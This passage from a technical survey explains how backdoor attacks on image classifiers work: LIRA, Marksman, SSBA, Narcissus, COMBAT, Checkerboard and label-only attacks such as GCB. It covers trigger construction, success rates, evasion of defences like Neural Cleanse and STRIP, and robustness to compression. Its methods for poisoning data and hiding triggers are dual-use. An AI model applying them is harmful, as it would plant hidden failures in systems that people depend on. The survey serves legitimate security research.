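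The two-stage method approximates the formula, which requires a trigger that is optimal for the final classifier. The generator was last updated against a much earlier version of that classifier. In the second stage, the classifier adapts to the trigger, as it does in attacks with a predefined trigger.

The first stage needs the classifier's weights at every step, so LIRA is a training-control attack. The second stage needs only labelled images and ordinary training, and other attackers have made use of this by learning a trigger on a surrogate model.

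### Results on four datasets

Doan and colleagues tested LIRA on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-pixel-wide photographs in 200 classes. They used WaNet as the baseline. They round results to the nearest percent, so 100% in the table means 99.5% or more.

| Dataset | LIRA: clean accuracy | All-to-one success: LIRA | All-to-one success: WaNet | All-to-all success: LIRA | All-to-all success: WaNet |
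|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| German traffic signs | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58% | 100% | 99% | 59% | 58% |

LIRA's all-to-one attack worked on essentially every image in all four datasets, and clean accuracy was about the same as for a classifier trained without a backdoor. LIRA's learned trigger had an advantage of only one or two points over WaNet. The two attacks differed more in how visible their triggers were.

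The all-to-all results vary much more, and the classifiers' ordinary accuracy explains nearly all of the variation, as it did for WaNet on CelebA. If the trigger always made the network add one to whatever class it recognises, a classifier that is right on 58% of clean pictures would give the attacker's answer on 58% of triggered ones. On the rest, it would add one to the wrong class. The 59% on Tiny ImageNet is therefore about as good as such an attack can get with that classifier.

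LIRA slightly exceeds clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and on the traffic signs. Differences of one point may be chance or rounding, but a learned trigger could in principle produce them. The generator also takes the image as input, and it is trained to produce noise that leads to the right target. It could therefore learn to recognise some of the classes and encode information about them in the noise, which a fixed warp cannot do.

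Doan and colleagues tried limits on the noise size from 0.001 to 0.1 and saw no significant difference in performance. In the supplement, they describe the attack as nearly optimal at 0.002, about half a brightness level.

### The original defence tests

Neural Cleanse didn't flag LIRA on any of the four datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the backdoored networks got lower scores than clean ones. The LIRA paper states that a score below 2 indicates a backdoor, but Neural Cleanse flags scores above 2. The paper's conclusion is consistent with the correct rule, so this appears to be a slip in the text.

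Doan and colleagues find the result impressive because they see LIRA's trigger as related to a patch, the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse looks for. WaNet's success doesn't surprise them, since a warp is nothing like a patch. But LIRA's noise covers the whole image and varies between images, so it isn't much like a patch either.

The low scores are more likely due to the trigger's variation between images than to its faintness. Neural Cleanse measures a patch by adding up its mask values, and a mask value of 0.01 is enough to change a mid-grey pixel by 0.005. Mask values of 0.01 across the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image add up to about 10, close to the total of 9 for a three-by-three patch. If one faint pattern worked on every image, Neural Cleanse could therefore in principle find it and flag the network.

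That explanation doesn't fully account for why LIRA passed Neural Cleanse without a cross-trigger mode or a diversity loss. In the Input-Aware experiments, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoored network when Nguyen and Tran removed the cross-trigger mode. Testing whether LIRA's noise for one image works on another could explain the difference, but Doan and colleagues don't report such a test.

Triggered and clean images had similar STRIP entropy scores in both the all-to-one and the all-to-all attacks. The LIRA paper explains that when the defender blends two images x₁ and x₂, the noise in the mixture is generally not what the generator g would have made for the mixture, since g(x₁) + g(x₂) may differ from g(x₁ + x₂). An equal blend also halves the noise, from at most 1.3 levels to about 0.6. The backdoor therefore tends to stop working, as WaNet's does.

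The supplement adds two more tests. With Fine-Pruning, the backdoor never weakened much faster than the classifier itself, so a defender couldn't remove the backdoor without ruining the classifier. Spectral signatures, which fall outside LIRA's scenario as they did WaNet's, failed to separate 500 triggered images from 5,000 clean ones. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction were almost the same for clean and triggered images.

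All of these defences were older than LIRA, and none targeted image-specific noise. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) instead search whole families of possible triggers for one with a high attack success rate, using only the model's outputs. They report almost perfect detection across a range of attacks and say the method also detects learned triggers.

### Can such a small change survive?

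An attacker who controls training can feed the generator's exact output to the network, but attacking the finished model usually requires submitting an image file, and most files store brightness in whole levels. Neither the LIRA paper nor its supplement reports what happens to the trigger after rounding, compression or being photographed, so any estimate has to rely on arithmetic and tests of other triggers.

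The simplest case is rounding. A clean pixel in an ordinary file already has a whole-number value, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a level and turns any change between half a level and the 1.3-level limit into one full level. The dark-to-light row in the earlier example would round to 101, 99, 200, 199, so its noise would go from 1.2, −0.9, 0.3, −1.1 to 1, −1, 0, −1, losing only the third change. If the noise values were spread evenly over the permitted range, rounding would erase about 39% of them.

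At the smaller limit of ε = 0.001, no pixel changes by more than about a quarter of a level, so rounding the values to save the image restores the clean original exactly. Yet Doan and colleagues report that LIRA performed about as well at 0.001 as at larger values. If the clean pixels had whole-number values, the network in that test must have received unrounded numbers. The result shows how sensitive a network can become to small changes, but an attacker couldn't reproduce it by uploading an ordinary image file.

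A network can learn a change of one level. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong, 2022) describes a trigger that changes fewer than 1% of an image's pixels, each by a magnitude of 1. Rounding alone probably wouldn't defeat LIRA at 0.005, particularly if the attacker also rounded the triggered images during training.

Compression is a greater threat. JPEG describes each small block of an image as a sum of coarse and fine waves and rounds the strength of each wave to a whole number of steps, with larger steps for most of the finer waves. Suppose the noise adds 6 units to a coarse wave and 6 to a fine one, and the clean image has neither. If the steps are 5 for the coarse wave and 20 for the fine one, JPEG rounds the strengths to 5 and 0, which keeps most of the coarse part of the noise but removes the fine part.

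Yang and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with a checkerboard trigger that alternates at every pixel, the finest possible pattern. JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 cut the attack's success rate below 1% at every trigger strength they tried. A checkerboard with larger squares survived mild compression better. They also removed the finest waves directly by deleting a block of wave strengths. With a trigger strength of 20 levels, about 15 times LIRA's limit, the attack succeeded 95.53% of the time after they deleted a two-by-two block, but less than 4% of the time after they deleted a block of four by four or larger.

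Many other faint triggers have the same weakness. Li, Chen and Chen (2026) found in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* that invisible triggers often depend on fine detail, and that attack success fell as compression grew stronger. Their attacker supplies poisoned data that someone compresses before training, so compression can stop the network from learning the trigger. A LIRA attacker controls training, so the trigger only needs to survive compression in test images.

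The closest evidence on LIRA itself comes from image-compression networks, not classifiers. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) tests a LIRA-style trigger that makes such a network reproduce pictures badly. A lower signal-to-noise ratio means a worse picture and a more successful attack. The ratio was about 21.6 decibels with the trigger and rose back to about 30 after mild JPEG compression (quality 90), so the attack lost much of its effect. Reducing the colour depth from eight bits to seven, which rounds pixel values more coarsely, left the ratio at about 21.5. This pattern fits the arithmetic, but a compression network responds differently from a classifier, and the noise may have been stronger than in the original LIRA experiments.

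An attacker who runs the training can prepare for compression. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains the network to extract consistent features from compressed and uncompressed triggered images. At JPEG quality settings above 30, the attack worked almost as well on compressed CIFAR-10 images as on uncompressed ones. On a set of face photographs, it succeeded more than 80% of the time at settings above 50. A random-noise trigger, the one most like LIRA's, worked poorly at settings below 50.

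A larger trigger can survive much heavier distortion. Nguyen and Tran blurred CIFAR-10 images with visible Input-Aware triggers so heavily that clean accuracy fell from 94.65% to 35.24%, and the attack still succeeded 99.67% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the blur may have pushed clean images into the target class too. Their all-to-all version avoids this problem because no single class counts as success for every image. With moderate blur, its clean accuracy was 68.37% and its attack success was 66.63%, so the trigger still worked on nearly every image that the network could recognise.

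A camera combines several of these distortions, because it adds sensor noise, changes the brightness, resamples the picture and usually saves it as a JPEG. WaNet's trigger usually survived a photograph of a screen, but its warp moves visible edges. LIRA's noise is so faint that viewers in the human study were close to guessing, and it is probably smaller than the errors a camera introduces, which would make the trigger fragile. LIRA as published is therefore best suited to an attacker who can submit digital images directly, preferably in a lossless format.

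### Two successors: Wasserstein Backdoor and Marksman

Doan, Lao and Li, three of LIRA's four creators, extended it in two directions. One was to make triggered images harder to detect from the network's internal activity. Some defences examine the last layer before the output, where triggered images often form a separate group. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* presents an attack called Wasserstein Backdoor, which keeps LIRA's bounded noise and two-stage training but adds a penalty to the generator's loss. The penalty grows as the internal activity for triggered images moves away from that for clean ones.

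It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one set must move to match another set. For single numbers, the distance is easy to calculate by sorting both sets, pairing them in order, averaging the squared differences and taking the square root. If a measurement is 1, 2, 3 on three clean images and 2, 4, 6 on three triggered ones, the differences are 1, 2 and 3. Their squares average about 4.7, so the distance is about 2.2.

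The layer has 512 numbers per image. A common way to handle this is to project the points onto thousands of random directions and combine the distances along them. Doan and colleagues use only one direction per class, taken from the weights that turn this layer into the network's output, so CIFAR-10 needs ten. They report that this gives a much steadier estimate.

The penalty compares whole groups of images, so a triggered ship can produce activity like that of a clean airplane rather than a clean ship. In an all-to-all attack with equally common classes, the triggered and clean groups could match completely, because every class loses its own images and gains the same number from another. In an all-to-one attack, the penalty can reduce the separation between the groups but not remove it, because all the triggered images have to end up in one class while the clean ones are spread over all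 classes.

The other extension concerns the target. An ordinary backdoor sends a given image to one class that the attacker fixed before training. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, let the attacker choose any class at the moment of attack. Their generator takes the desired class c as well as the image:

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x),  with f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c.

The network can thus classify the same photograph of a cat as a ship or a truck, depending on which kind of noise is added. Doan and colleagues found that planting a separate patch for each class reduced either clean accuracy or attack success. Earlier attacks with a choice of target worked with at most four classes.

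Marksman also avoids the limit on all-to-all attacks, because its generator is given the target class and the classifier doesn't need to recognise the picture's true class first. In several experiments, the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

The training keeps LIRA's delayed updates, changing the trigger only about once per epoch, but has no separate second stage. It also rewards the generator for making the noise larger, within a limit, so that the pattern spreads over the whole image. The limit is 0.05, or almost 13 brightness levels, which is ten times LIRA's. Such noise should easily survive rounding, though its resistance to compression would still depend on how fine the pattern is.

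Doan and colleagues say that Marksman easily gets past defences designed for a single target class. This is fairly easy to explain for Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with an unusually small patch. When every class is a target, none needs to have one.

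## Triggers learned without control of the victim's training

LIRA trains its trigger generator using the victim model's weights while they are still changing. An attacker who only supplies data never sees those weights and has to finish learning the trigger before delivering the images, usually with a surrogate model.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues note in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) that the attacker can train a surrogate classifier on data that resembles the victim's. The attack then depends on transfer, the tendency of examples designed against one network to work on another. Three well-known data-only attacks, SSBA, Narcissus and COMBAT, learn their triggers in different ways, and SSBA uses no surrogate.

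### SSBA: a hidden message in every picture

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) aimed to give each image its own trigger, as the Input-Aware attack does, but without changing the victim's training. Their attack appears in benchmarks as SSBA, short for "sample-specific backdoor attack".

One attack uses a tool from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network takes a picture and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a similar picture with the string hidden in it. A decoder network recovers the string from that picture. The two networks are trained together to minimize a sum of four penalties. Three increase as the encoded picture departs from the original, and the fourth increases with the decoder's errors in recovering the string.

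Once the encoder works, the attacker runs it on some pictures, relabels them as the target class and delivers the dataset. The trigger function is T(x) = E(x, s), where E is the encoder and s is the string. The encoder fits the noise to each picture, so the residual T(x) − x varies even though s is fixed.

SSBA is an unusual learned trigger because neither of its networks is a classifier. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess what kind of network the victim will use. But the attack relies on the victim's network learning to detect the messages that the encoder hides, and nothing in the encoder's training makes the noise easy for a classifier to learn.

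In the main experiments, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training pictures and trained a ResNet-18. They used 100,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and 38,000 photographs of 100 celebrities, and kept a fifth of the celebrity photographs for testing.

| Dataset | Attack success: SSBA | Attack success: patch | Clean accuracy, no backdoor → SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 99.5% | 99.7% | 85.8% → 85.5% |
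| Celebrity faces | 100% | 100% | 97.3% → 96.5% |

At this poisoning rate, the network learned image-specific noise about as well as a constant patch. With 2% of the images poisoned, SSBA still succeeded more than 95% of the time on both datasets.

Training the encoder took 7 hours and 35 minutes for ImageNet and 3 hours and 40 minutes for the faces. The trained encoder then took 0.2 seconds per picture. An attacker can also reuse an encoder on a different dataset. Triggers from an encoder trained on faces worked 99.4% of the time on ImageNet, and triggers from one trained on ImageNet worked 99.5% of the time on faces. The attacker therefore needs only pictures of the same size, not the victim's dataset, to build the trigger function.

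Li and colleagues also added the noise made for one test picture to another. The success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on the faces, which they suggest is because faces resemble one another. The triggers are sample-specific by their definition on both datasets, since no two pictures get the same one, but the face recogniser had evidently learned something that all the noise patterns share. Nguyen and Tran had trained their Input-Aware classifier to ignore mismatched triggers, but SSBA has no such step.

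### Narcissus: a pattern that exaggerates the target class

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) addresses the harder problem of keeping the labels correct. The attacker could be someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a face recogniser's dataset. This person can alter those photographs, but has no access to anyone else's and may not know who else is in the dataset.

Two earlier clean-label attacks, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent, needed more information, including data from classes other than the target. In both, the attacker picks an arbitrary patch as the trigger, keeps it fixed, and never shows it in the training data. To make a network classify patched dogs as birds, a Hidden Trigger attacker alters photographs of birds until a network's internal features for them resemble those of a patched dog. A Sleeper Agent attacker alters the birds so that training on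 them pushes the weights in the same direction as training on patched dogs labelled "bird". Each attack redirects only one chosen class to the target.

Narcissus optimises the trigger itself. It is a single pattern v, added to every picture, so T(x) = x + v as in SIG. The attacker looks for the v that

minimises  Σ L(f_s(x + v), t),  with no value of v above ε or below −ε.

Here f_s is the surrogate, t is the target class, and the sum covers only pictures that already belong to t. If the target is "bird", every x is a bird, so the search finds a pattern that increases the surrogate's confidence that these pictures show birds. The pattern acts as an additional, very consistent feature of the class rather than competing with its genuine features.

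The surrogate still has to distinguish birds from something else, so Zeng and colleagues first train it on public pictures of a similar kind that share no classes with the victim's data, and then briefly on the target class. For CIFAR-10, they used public pictures from Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Poisoned pictures | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy, no backdoor → Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
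| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97.36% | 95.59% → 95.20% |
| PubFig (83 people's faces) | 3 | 0.024% | 99.89% | 93.64% → 93.28% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 85.81% | 64.82% → 64.65% |

The pattern changed no pixel in the training pictures by more than 16 levels out of 255. At test time, Zeng and colleagues tripled its strength, allowing changes of up to 48 levels.

With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, a BadNets patch succeeded 88.12% of the time when the pictures had wrong labels and 2.60% when they had correct ones. The learned pattern did better with correct labels than the patch did with wrong ones. In the same comparison, the attack succeeded only 0.44% of the time on an unpoisoned network, which suggests that the 25 pictures create the backdoor and that the pattern is not simply a strong adversarial example.

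The trigger also transfers between datasets. With a surrogate trained only on the public pictures, the attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 85.88% of the time. The results provide less evidence of transfer between architectures, because the surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-18s, but Zeng and colleagues report that the pattern also works on a different architecture. They argue that the direction towards the inside of a class depends mainly on where that class's pictures lie, and less on where a particular network's boundaries are.

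### COMBAT: a generator trained against a stand-in

*COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) is closer to LIRA. It alternates between training a surrogate classifier on the poisoned data and adjusting a trigger generator to that surrogate. The attacker then uses the generator to poison pictures of the target class, leaves their labels correct and hands them to the victim.

Unlike LIRA's trigger, COMBAT's must work on a network that was not used to design it, and the poisoned training images must keep their correct labels.

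Huynh and colleagues claim that COMBAT achieves near-perfect success rates and can handle several target classes and types of trigger. Yang and colleagues, who developed the Checkerboard attack, later ran COMBAT on CIFAR-10 with its published settings and 500 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 1%. It succeeded 92.18% of the time.

### What the attacker needs in place of access

The three attacks have different requirements.

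| Attack | Networks the attacker trains | Labels | What has to carry over to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSBA | Encoder and decoder | Wrong | The encoder's noise is noticeable to the victim's classifier |
| Narcissus | Surrogate classifier | Correct | A pattern typical of the class for the surrogate is also easy for the victim to link to it |
| COMBAT | Generator and surrogate classifier | Correct | A trigger that works on the surrogate also works on the victim |

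Optimising a trigger takes more computation than using a predefined one. On a single graphics card, Yang and colleagues found that Narcissus, COMBAT and four other optimised clean-label attacks generally took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds (about 17 minutes to 28 hours) to produce the poisoned pictures. COMBAT took at least 100,000 seconds on 100 ImageNet classes, while SIG took less than a tenth of a second. Cinà and colleagues make a similar comparison between LIRA and BadNets, and conclude that predefined triggers suit attackers who are short of time or resources.

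Transfer is harder to estimate because the attacker usually can't test the victim's network before delivering the data. An attacker who runs the training can keep adjusting until the backdoor works, while one who only supplies data has to rely on results from the surrogate model.

A supplier can also keep a simple trigger and choose more carefully which pictures to poison. *Wicked Oddities* proposes this for attackers who know nothing about the victim's model or the other classes.

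### Checkerboard: is learning necessary?

According to Abbasi and colleagues, clean-label attacks typically need elaborate optimisation, more access to the model or surrogate data. Yang and colleagues challenge this with Checkerboard, whose trigger, like SIG's, comes from a formula. The trigger brightens and darkens alternate pixels by the same amount, in a chessboard pattern. At strength 10, it changes a row of four pixels from 100, 100, 200, 200 to 110, 90, 210, 190.

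They argue that a trigger should stand out from the natural variation between pictures, and they measure this with the Fisher discriminant ratio. For any weighted sum of the pixels, the ratio is the squared difference between its averages on clean and triggered pictures, divided by the sum of its variances on the two sets. If a trigger shifts a sum by 10 and the sum has a standard deviation of 50 on both sets, the ratio is 10² / (2 × 50²) = 0.02. If the standard deviation is 5, the same shift gives a ratio of 2. The best trigger therefore shifts a sum that normally varies little between pictures.

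With the most revealing choice of weights, the ratio for a pattern δ added at strength α is

(α² / 2) δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together. The attacker doesn't have the data to calculate Σ, so Yang and colleagues replace it with assumptions about natural images. They give all three colour channels the same pattern, which limits the trigger to changes in brightness. They also assume that each pixel tends to resemble the four pixels directly above, below, left and right of it. The quantity to maximise becomes

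λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²,

where Σ is now an ordinary summation sign. Each gᵢ is the pattern's value at one pixel, between −1 and 1, the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs, and λ and β are positive constants. On a row of four pixels, the patterns compare as follows.

| Pattern | Values | Sum over neighbouring pairs | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
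| One SIG wave | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Checkerboard | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 12 | 4 |

Each pair can contribute at most 4 and each pixel at most 1. The checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere because adjacent pixels always have opposite signs. The only other pattern that does this is the checkerboard with its signs reversed. The constants λ and β change the score but not which patterns maximise it.

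The result resembles a rule from Wang, Kundu and colleagues that a trigger should point in the direction where the density of clean data falls fastest. But their theorem assumes that the attacker relabels the poisoned images, so it doesn't apply directly to a clean-label attack.

### How Checkerboard compares with SIG and the learned attacks

Checkerboard succeeded 95.72% of the time with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, a poisoning rate of 0.04%, and changes of at most 10 levels out of 255. Clean accuracy was 94.55%, compared with 94.14% for an unpoisoned network. The pattern worked on the unpoisoned network at most 5.20% of the time, so the backdoor had to come from training. The success rate averaged 93.04% over all ten target classes. With a single poisoned picture, the success rate was 74.41%.

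Yang and colleagues ran the other attacks under the same limits. In a separate comparison, they gave every attack 500 poisoned images. The other attacks used their published settings, and Checkerboard used changes of up to 16 levels.

| CIFAR-10 attack | 20 pictures, up to 10 levels | Same, with the test trigger 1.5 times as strong | 500 pictures, published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 0.36% | 0.37% | 92.5% |
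| Narcissus | 0.53% | 0.97% | 50.1% |
| COMBAT | 6.08% | 23.17% | 92.18% |
| Checkerboard | 95.72% | 99.76% | 100% |

The surrogates had the same architecture as the victim, which favoured the learned attacks, though the limit of 10 levels did not. Zeng and colleagues had allowed Narcissus 16 levels in training and 48 at test time, and reported 97.36% from only 25 pictures. The tighter limit could explain much of the drop to 0.53%, but not why Narcissus reached only 50.1% with 500 pictures and its published settings. The target classes also differed, "bird" in one study and "airplane" in the other. Until someone accounts for the gap, the low figures are weak evidence against Narcissus.

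With 500 pictures, SIG, a wave that Barni and colleagues chose by hand, did as well as COMBAT's generator, which can take hours to train. The two attacks may alter pixels by different amounts in this comparison, but SIG's result shows that an attacker with enough poisoned pictures doesn't need a learned trigger.

All of these attacks work less well on large photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues poisoned 520 pictures with changes of up to 16 levels. Checkerboard succeeded 83.76% of the time, COMBAT 57.68%, Narcissus 10.25% and SIG 0.11%. The poisoning rate was only 0.4%, but the 520 pictures made up 40% of the target class, far more than most suppliers would control. With 460 pictures, Checkerboard succeeded 59.23% of the time.

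Making the checkerboard pattern requires no data, but the attacker still needs images of the target class to apply it to. *DFB* (2023) had already claimed a clean-label attack that requires no access to the training set, only knowledge of the target class.

### What the proof covers

The proof establishes which pattern maximises a score under certain assumptions, but not whether a network trained on the poisoned data will learn that pattern. Yang and colleagues say that only experiments can answer that. They tested eight patterns on CIFAR-10 with the same 20-picture budget.

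| Pattern | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.15% |
| Calculated from the real covariance, any colours | 10.23% |
| Calculated from the real covariance, brightness only | 93.48% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard with squares of 2 × 2 pixels | 33.93% |
| Checkerboard with squares of one pixel | 95.72% |

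The checkerboard did best, but several of the other results are evidence against using the score to predict success. For the two calculated patterns, Yang and colleagues used the real covariance of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. The search that could vary colour freely included every pattern available to the brightness-only search, so it should find at least as high a Fisher ratio, although the method guarantees only a local optimum. Yet its pattern succeeded only about a ninth as often. A high Fisher ratio is therefore not enough, and much of the attack's strength comes from using brightness alone. Yang and colleagues justify that restriction by what vision networks are likely to detect, which the score doesn't measure.

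Horizontal and vertical stripes have equal scores on a square picture, but their success rates differ by more than 25 points, so the score alone doesn't explain the success rates. The ranking of patterns also depends on which neighbours the formula counts. If it includes diagonal neighbours and gives them more than about half the weight of direct ones, one-pixel stripes score higher than the checkerboard.

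Whether a network learns the pattern also depends on its design. With 20 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 98.83% of the time on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only 50.23% and 35.77% on two transformers, CCT and ViT-Small. With 100 poisoned pictures, the transformers' rates rose to 76.06% and 53.58%. Transformers process a picture as a set of patches and usually need more training data, which may be why they also had lower clean accuracy. Checkerboard needs no surrogate, but a supplier still can't be sure the victim's network will learn the trigger.

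### Triggers from generative models

Some recent attacks use image generators to change what a picture contains instead of adding a faint pattern to its pixels. In BAAT, a pretrained editing program adds a visible attribute to each poisoned picture, and the label stays correct. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, BAAT beat Checkerboard on the 100 ImageNet classes, with a success rate of 93.40%, but reached only 34.99% on CIFAR-10. BAAT does not limit how far a pixel can change, so the two attacks are not directly comparable.

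Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, consider a developer who enlarges a small training set with artificial pictures. The attacker poisons some of those pictures while generating them. Stable Diffusion, the generator they use, works on a compressed description z of a picture, which it cleans of noise step by step and then turns into pixels. Partway through, their attack, InvLBA, replaces z with

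z′ = (1 + w)z + b.

The attacker learns w and b against a frozen surrogate and uses the same values for every picture, but the change still depends on the picture because w multiplies z. For example, an entry of z equal to 2, with w = 0.1 and b = 0.3, becomes 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 = 2.5. An entry of −1, with w = 0.2 and b = 0, becomes −1 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0 = −1.2.

Xiang and colleagues developed InvLBA because attacks such as COMBAT worked poorly on generated pictures. Their explanation is that, after the attacker adds the trigger, an unpoisoned network still recognises the target class more confidently in generated pictures than in real ones. When confidence is low, the genuine features are weak and the network is more likely to learn the trigger, as Turner and colleagues had found. With existing attacks, the confidence averaged 0.33 on real pictures and 0.45 on generated ones from a ten-class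 ImageNet set, which fits the explanation. But on a set of pet photographs the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, a difference too small to explain much. Low confidence also can't be a general requirement, because Narcissus uses a pattern that raises the surrogate's confidence in the target class.

InvLBA increased attack success by 46.43% on average, according to Xiang and colleagues. They assume that the surrogate has the same architecture as the victim's network, reasoning that modern vision models often share similar components. The attacker must also control how the extra pictures are generated, which requires more access than an ordinary supplier has but less than control of training.

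### Changing only the labels

An attacker can plant a backdoor without altering any training pictures. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, assume a dishonest annotator who can see the pictures but can change only their labels. The trigger must therefore be a feature that some of the pictures already contain, such as a particular background colour.

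When the trigger is a natural feature, such as a certain background, a network that learns to associate it with "airplane" will also misclassify innocent test pictures with that background. In earlier label-only attacks, relabelling more pictures made the backdoor stronger but reduced clean accuracy. One of these attacks, FLIP, used a surrogate model to decide which labels to change. Xu and colleagues found it highly sensitive to a mismatch between the surrogate's architecture and the victim's, so it may not work when the two differ.

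Their own attack, GCB, looks for a feature that is rare enough to cause few mistakes and distinct enough for a network to learn from a few examples. They train three networks together:

- A generator G takes a picture x, its class y and a switch c, which is 0 or 1, and produces one of two versions of the picture.
- A discriminator tries to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generator towards features that occur naturally.
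- A recogniser Q tries to work out from a generated picture whether the switch was 0 or 1, which pushes the two versions apart.

All three receive the picture's class, and the switch is independent of it. This encourages the generator to use the switch to change things that vary within a class, such as the background, while preserving the features that identify the class.

The annotator then uses Q to score each real training picture outside the target class:

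score = Q(c = 1 | x, y) − Q(c = 0 | x, y).

If Q assigns an image to the switched-on version with probability 0.95, the image scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The annotator relabels the highest-scoring images as the target class but does not alter the images themselves. At test time, the attacker runs the generator with the switch on, so T(x, y) = G(x, 1, y).

Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the attack's success rate. The bound is 1 minus the network's error on real pictures of the selected kind, minus the total variation distance between the distributions of those pictures and the generated ones. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With an error of 0.01 and a distance of 0.03, the attack would succeed at least 96% of the time. The bound is useful only if the generator imitates the selected pictures closely, which has to be tested experimentally.

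On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues relabelled 0.5% of the pictures outside the target class, or about 225, and report a success rate of 97.9% and a drop of less than one percentage point in clean accuracy. Elsewhere in the paper they give 1% as their default rate, which would be 450 pictures. The success rate was 90.3% when the annotator could see only a tenth of the training data.

GCB requires very little access to the training data, but the attacker needs more information at test time than with most triggers. The generator must be given the true class of the picture it alters, and Xu and colleagues supplied the correct class in every test. A person can easily identify the class of a dog photograph, but an automated attack would have to estimate it, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how errors in that estimate would affect the attack. A reviewer could also find the wrong labels, as in any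 dirty-label attack.

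## How surveys classify these attacks, and where they disagree

The attacks described so far fall into a grid according to whether the attacker learned the trigger and whether the attacker needs to control the victim's training.

| | Attacker only supplies data | Attacker runs the training |
|---|---|---|
| **Predefined trigger** | Patched, Blended, SIG, Checkerboard; ReFool (borderline) | BppAttack; WaNet (borderline) |
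| **Learned trigger** | SSBA, Narcissus, COMBAT | LIRA, Input-Aware, Wasserstein Backdoor, Marksman |

ReFool and WaNet are borderline cases. In ReFool, the attacker clearly needs access only to the data, but trains networks to shortlist the reflections, which brings the attack closer to a learned trigger. WaNet's warp is clearly predefined, but it is less clear what access the attacker needs. Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker runs the training, but a version in which the attacker only supplied data lost less than one percentage point of attack success on CIFAR-10.

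BppAttack is a clearer example of a predefined trigger with control of training. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The trigger reduces the number of brightness levels in the picture and uses dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over nearby pixels, to keep the result looking smooth. Without dithering, keeping only the levels 0, 85, 170 and 255 would turn the row 100, 100, 200, 200 into 85, 85, 170, 170. The attacker then trains the network by contrastive learning, which someone who only supplies data can't do. This training pulls the network's internal features for related pictures together and pushes those for unrelated pictures apart. For each clean picture, the attacker includes an adversarial example of the same picture among those to be pushed away.

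The border between predefined and learned triggers also depends on what the attacker optimises against. In the grid, a trigger is learned if the attacker optimised it against a model. Wu and colleagues' survey also counts triggers optimised against clean images, which affects how an attack called DAR is classified. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, designed DAR to survive when a victim trains a new network to imitate the backdoored one on clean pictures. The attacker finds a feature that many training pictures already share, such as a similar 4-by-4-pixel patch in the bottom right corner, relabels the pictures that have it, and pastes the patch onto other pictures at test time.

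DAR takes candidate patches from real pictures and measures the distance from each one needed to include a set share of the pictures. It then chooses the candidate with the shortest distance. For example, if the feature is a single pixel with values 10, 12, 13, 90 and 200 in five pictures, and the share is 60%, DAR would choose 12, because three of the pictures are within 2 levels of it, whereas 10 and 13 would each need a distance of 3. This calculation uses pictures but no classifier, so DAR's trigger is learned by the survey's definition and predefined by the grid's. The access DAR needs is also unclear, because Lee and colleagues assume full control of training, although the poisoning itself changes only labels.

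### What the published schemes ask

Most surveys ask about access, but fewer ask whether the attacker learned the trigger.

| Scheme | Kinds of access | Separate heading for learned triggers? | Other headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Outside dataset, platform or model | Yes: optimised or non-optimised | Visibility, labels, sample-specificity, digital or physical |
| Guo and colleagues | Full or partial control of training | No | Corrupted or clean labels |
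| Wu and colleagues, attack survey | Control of data or of training | Yes: manually designed or learnable | Additivity, sample-specificity, static or dynamic |
| Wu and colleagues, BackdoorBench | Data poisoning or training-controllable | No | Visibility, coverage, additivity, sample-specificity, static or dynamic, labels |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Data poisoning or outsourced training | No | Coverage, static or dynamic, how the trigger changes the image |
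| Abbasi and colleagues | Dataset, model weights or inference | No | Trigger type, labels, internal representation, task |

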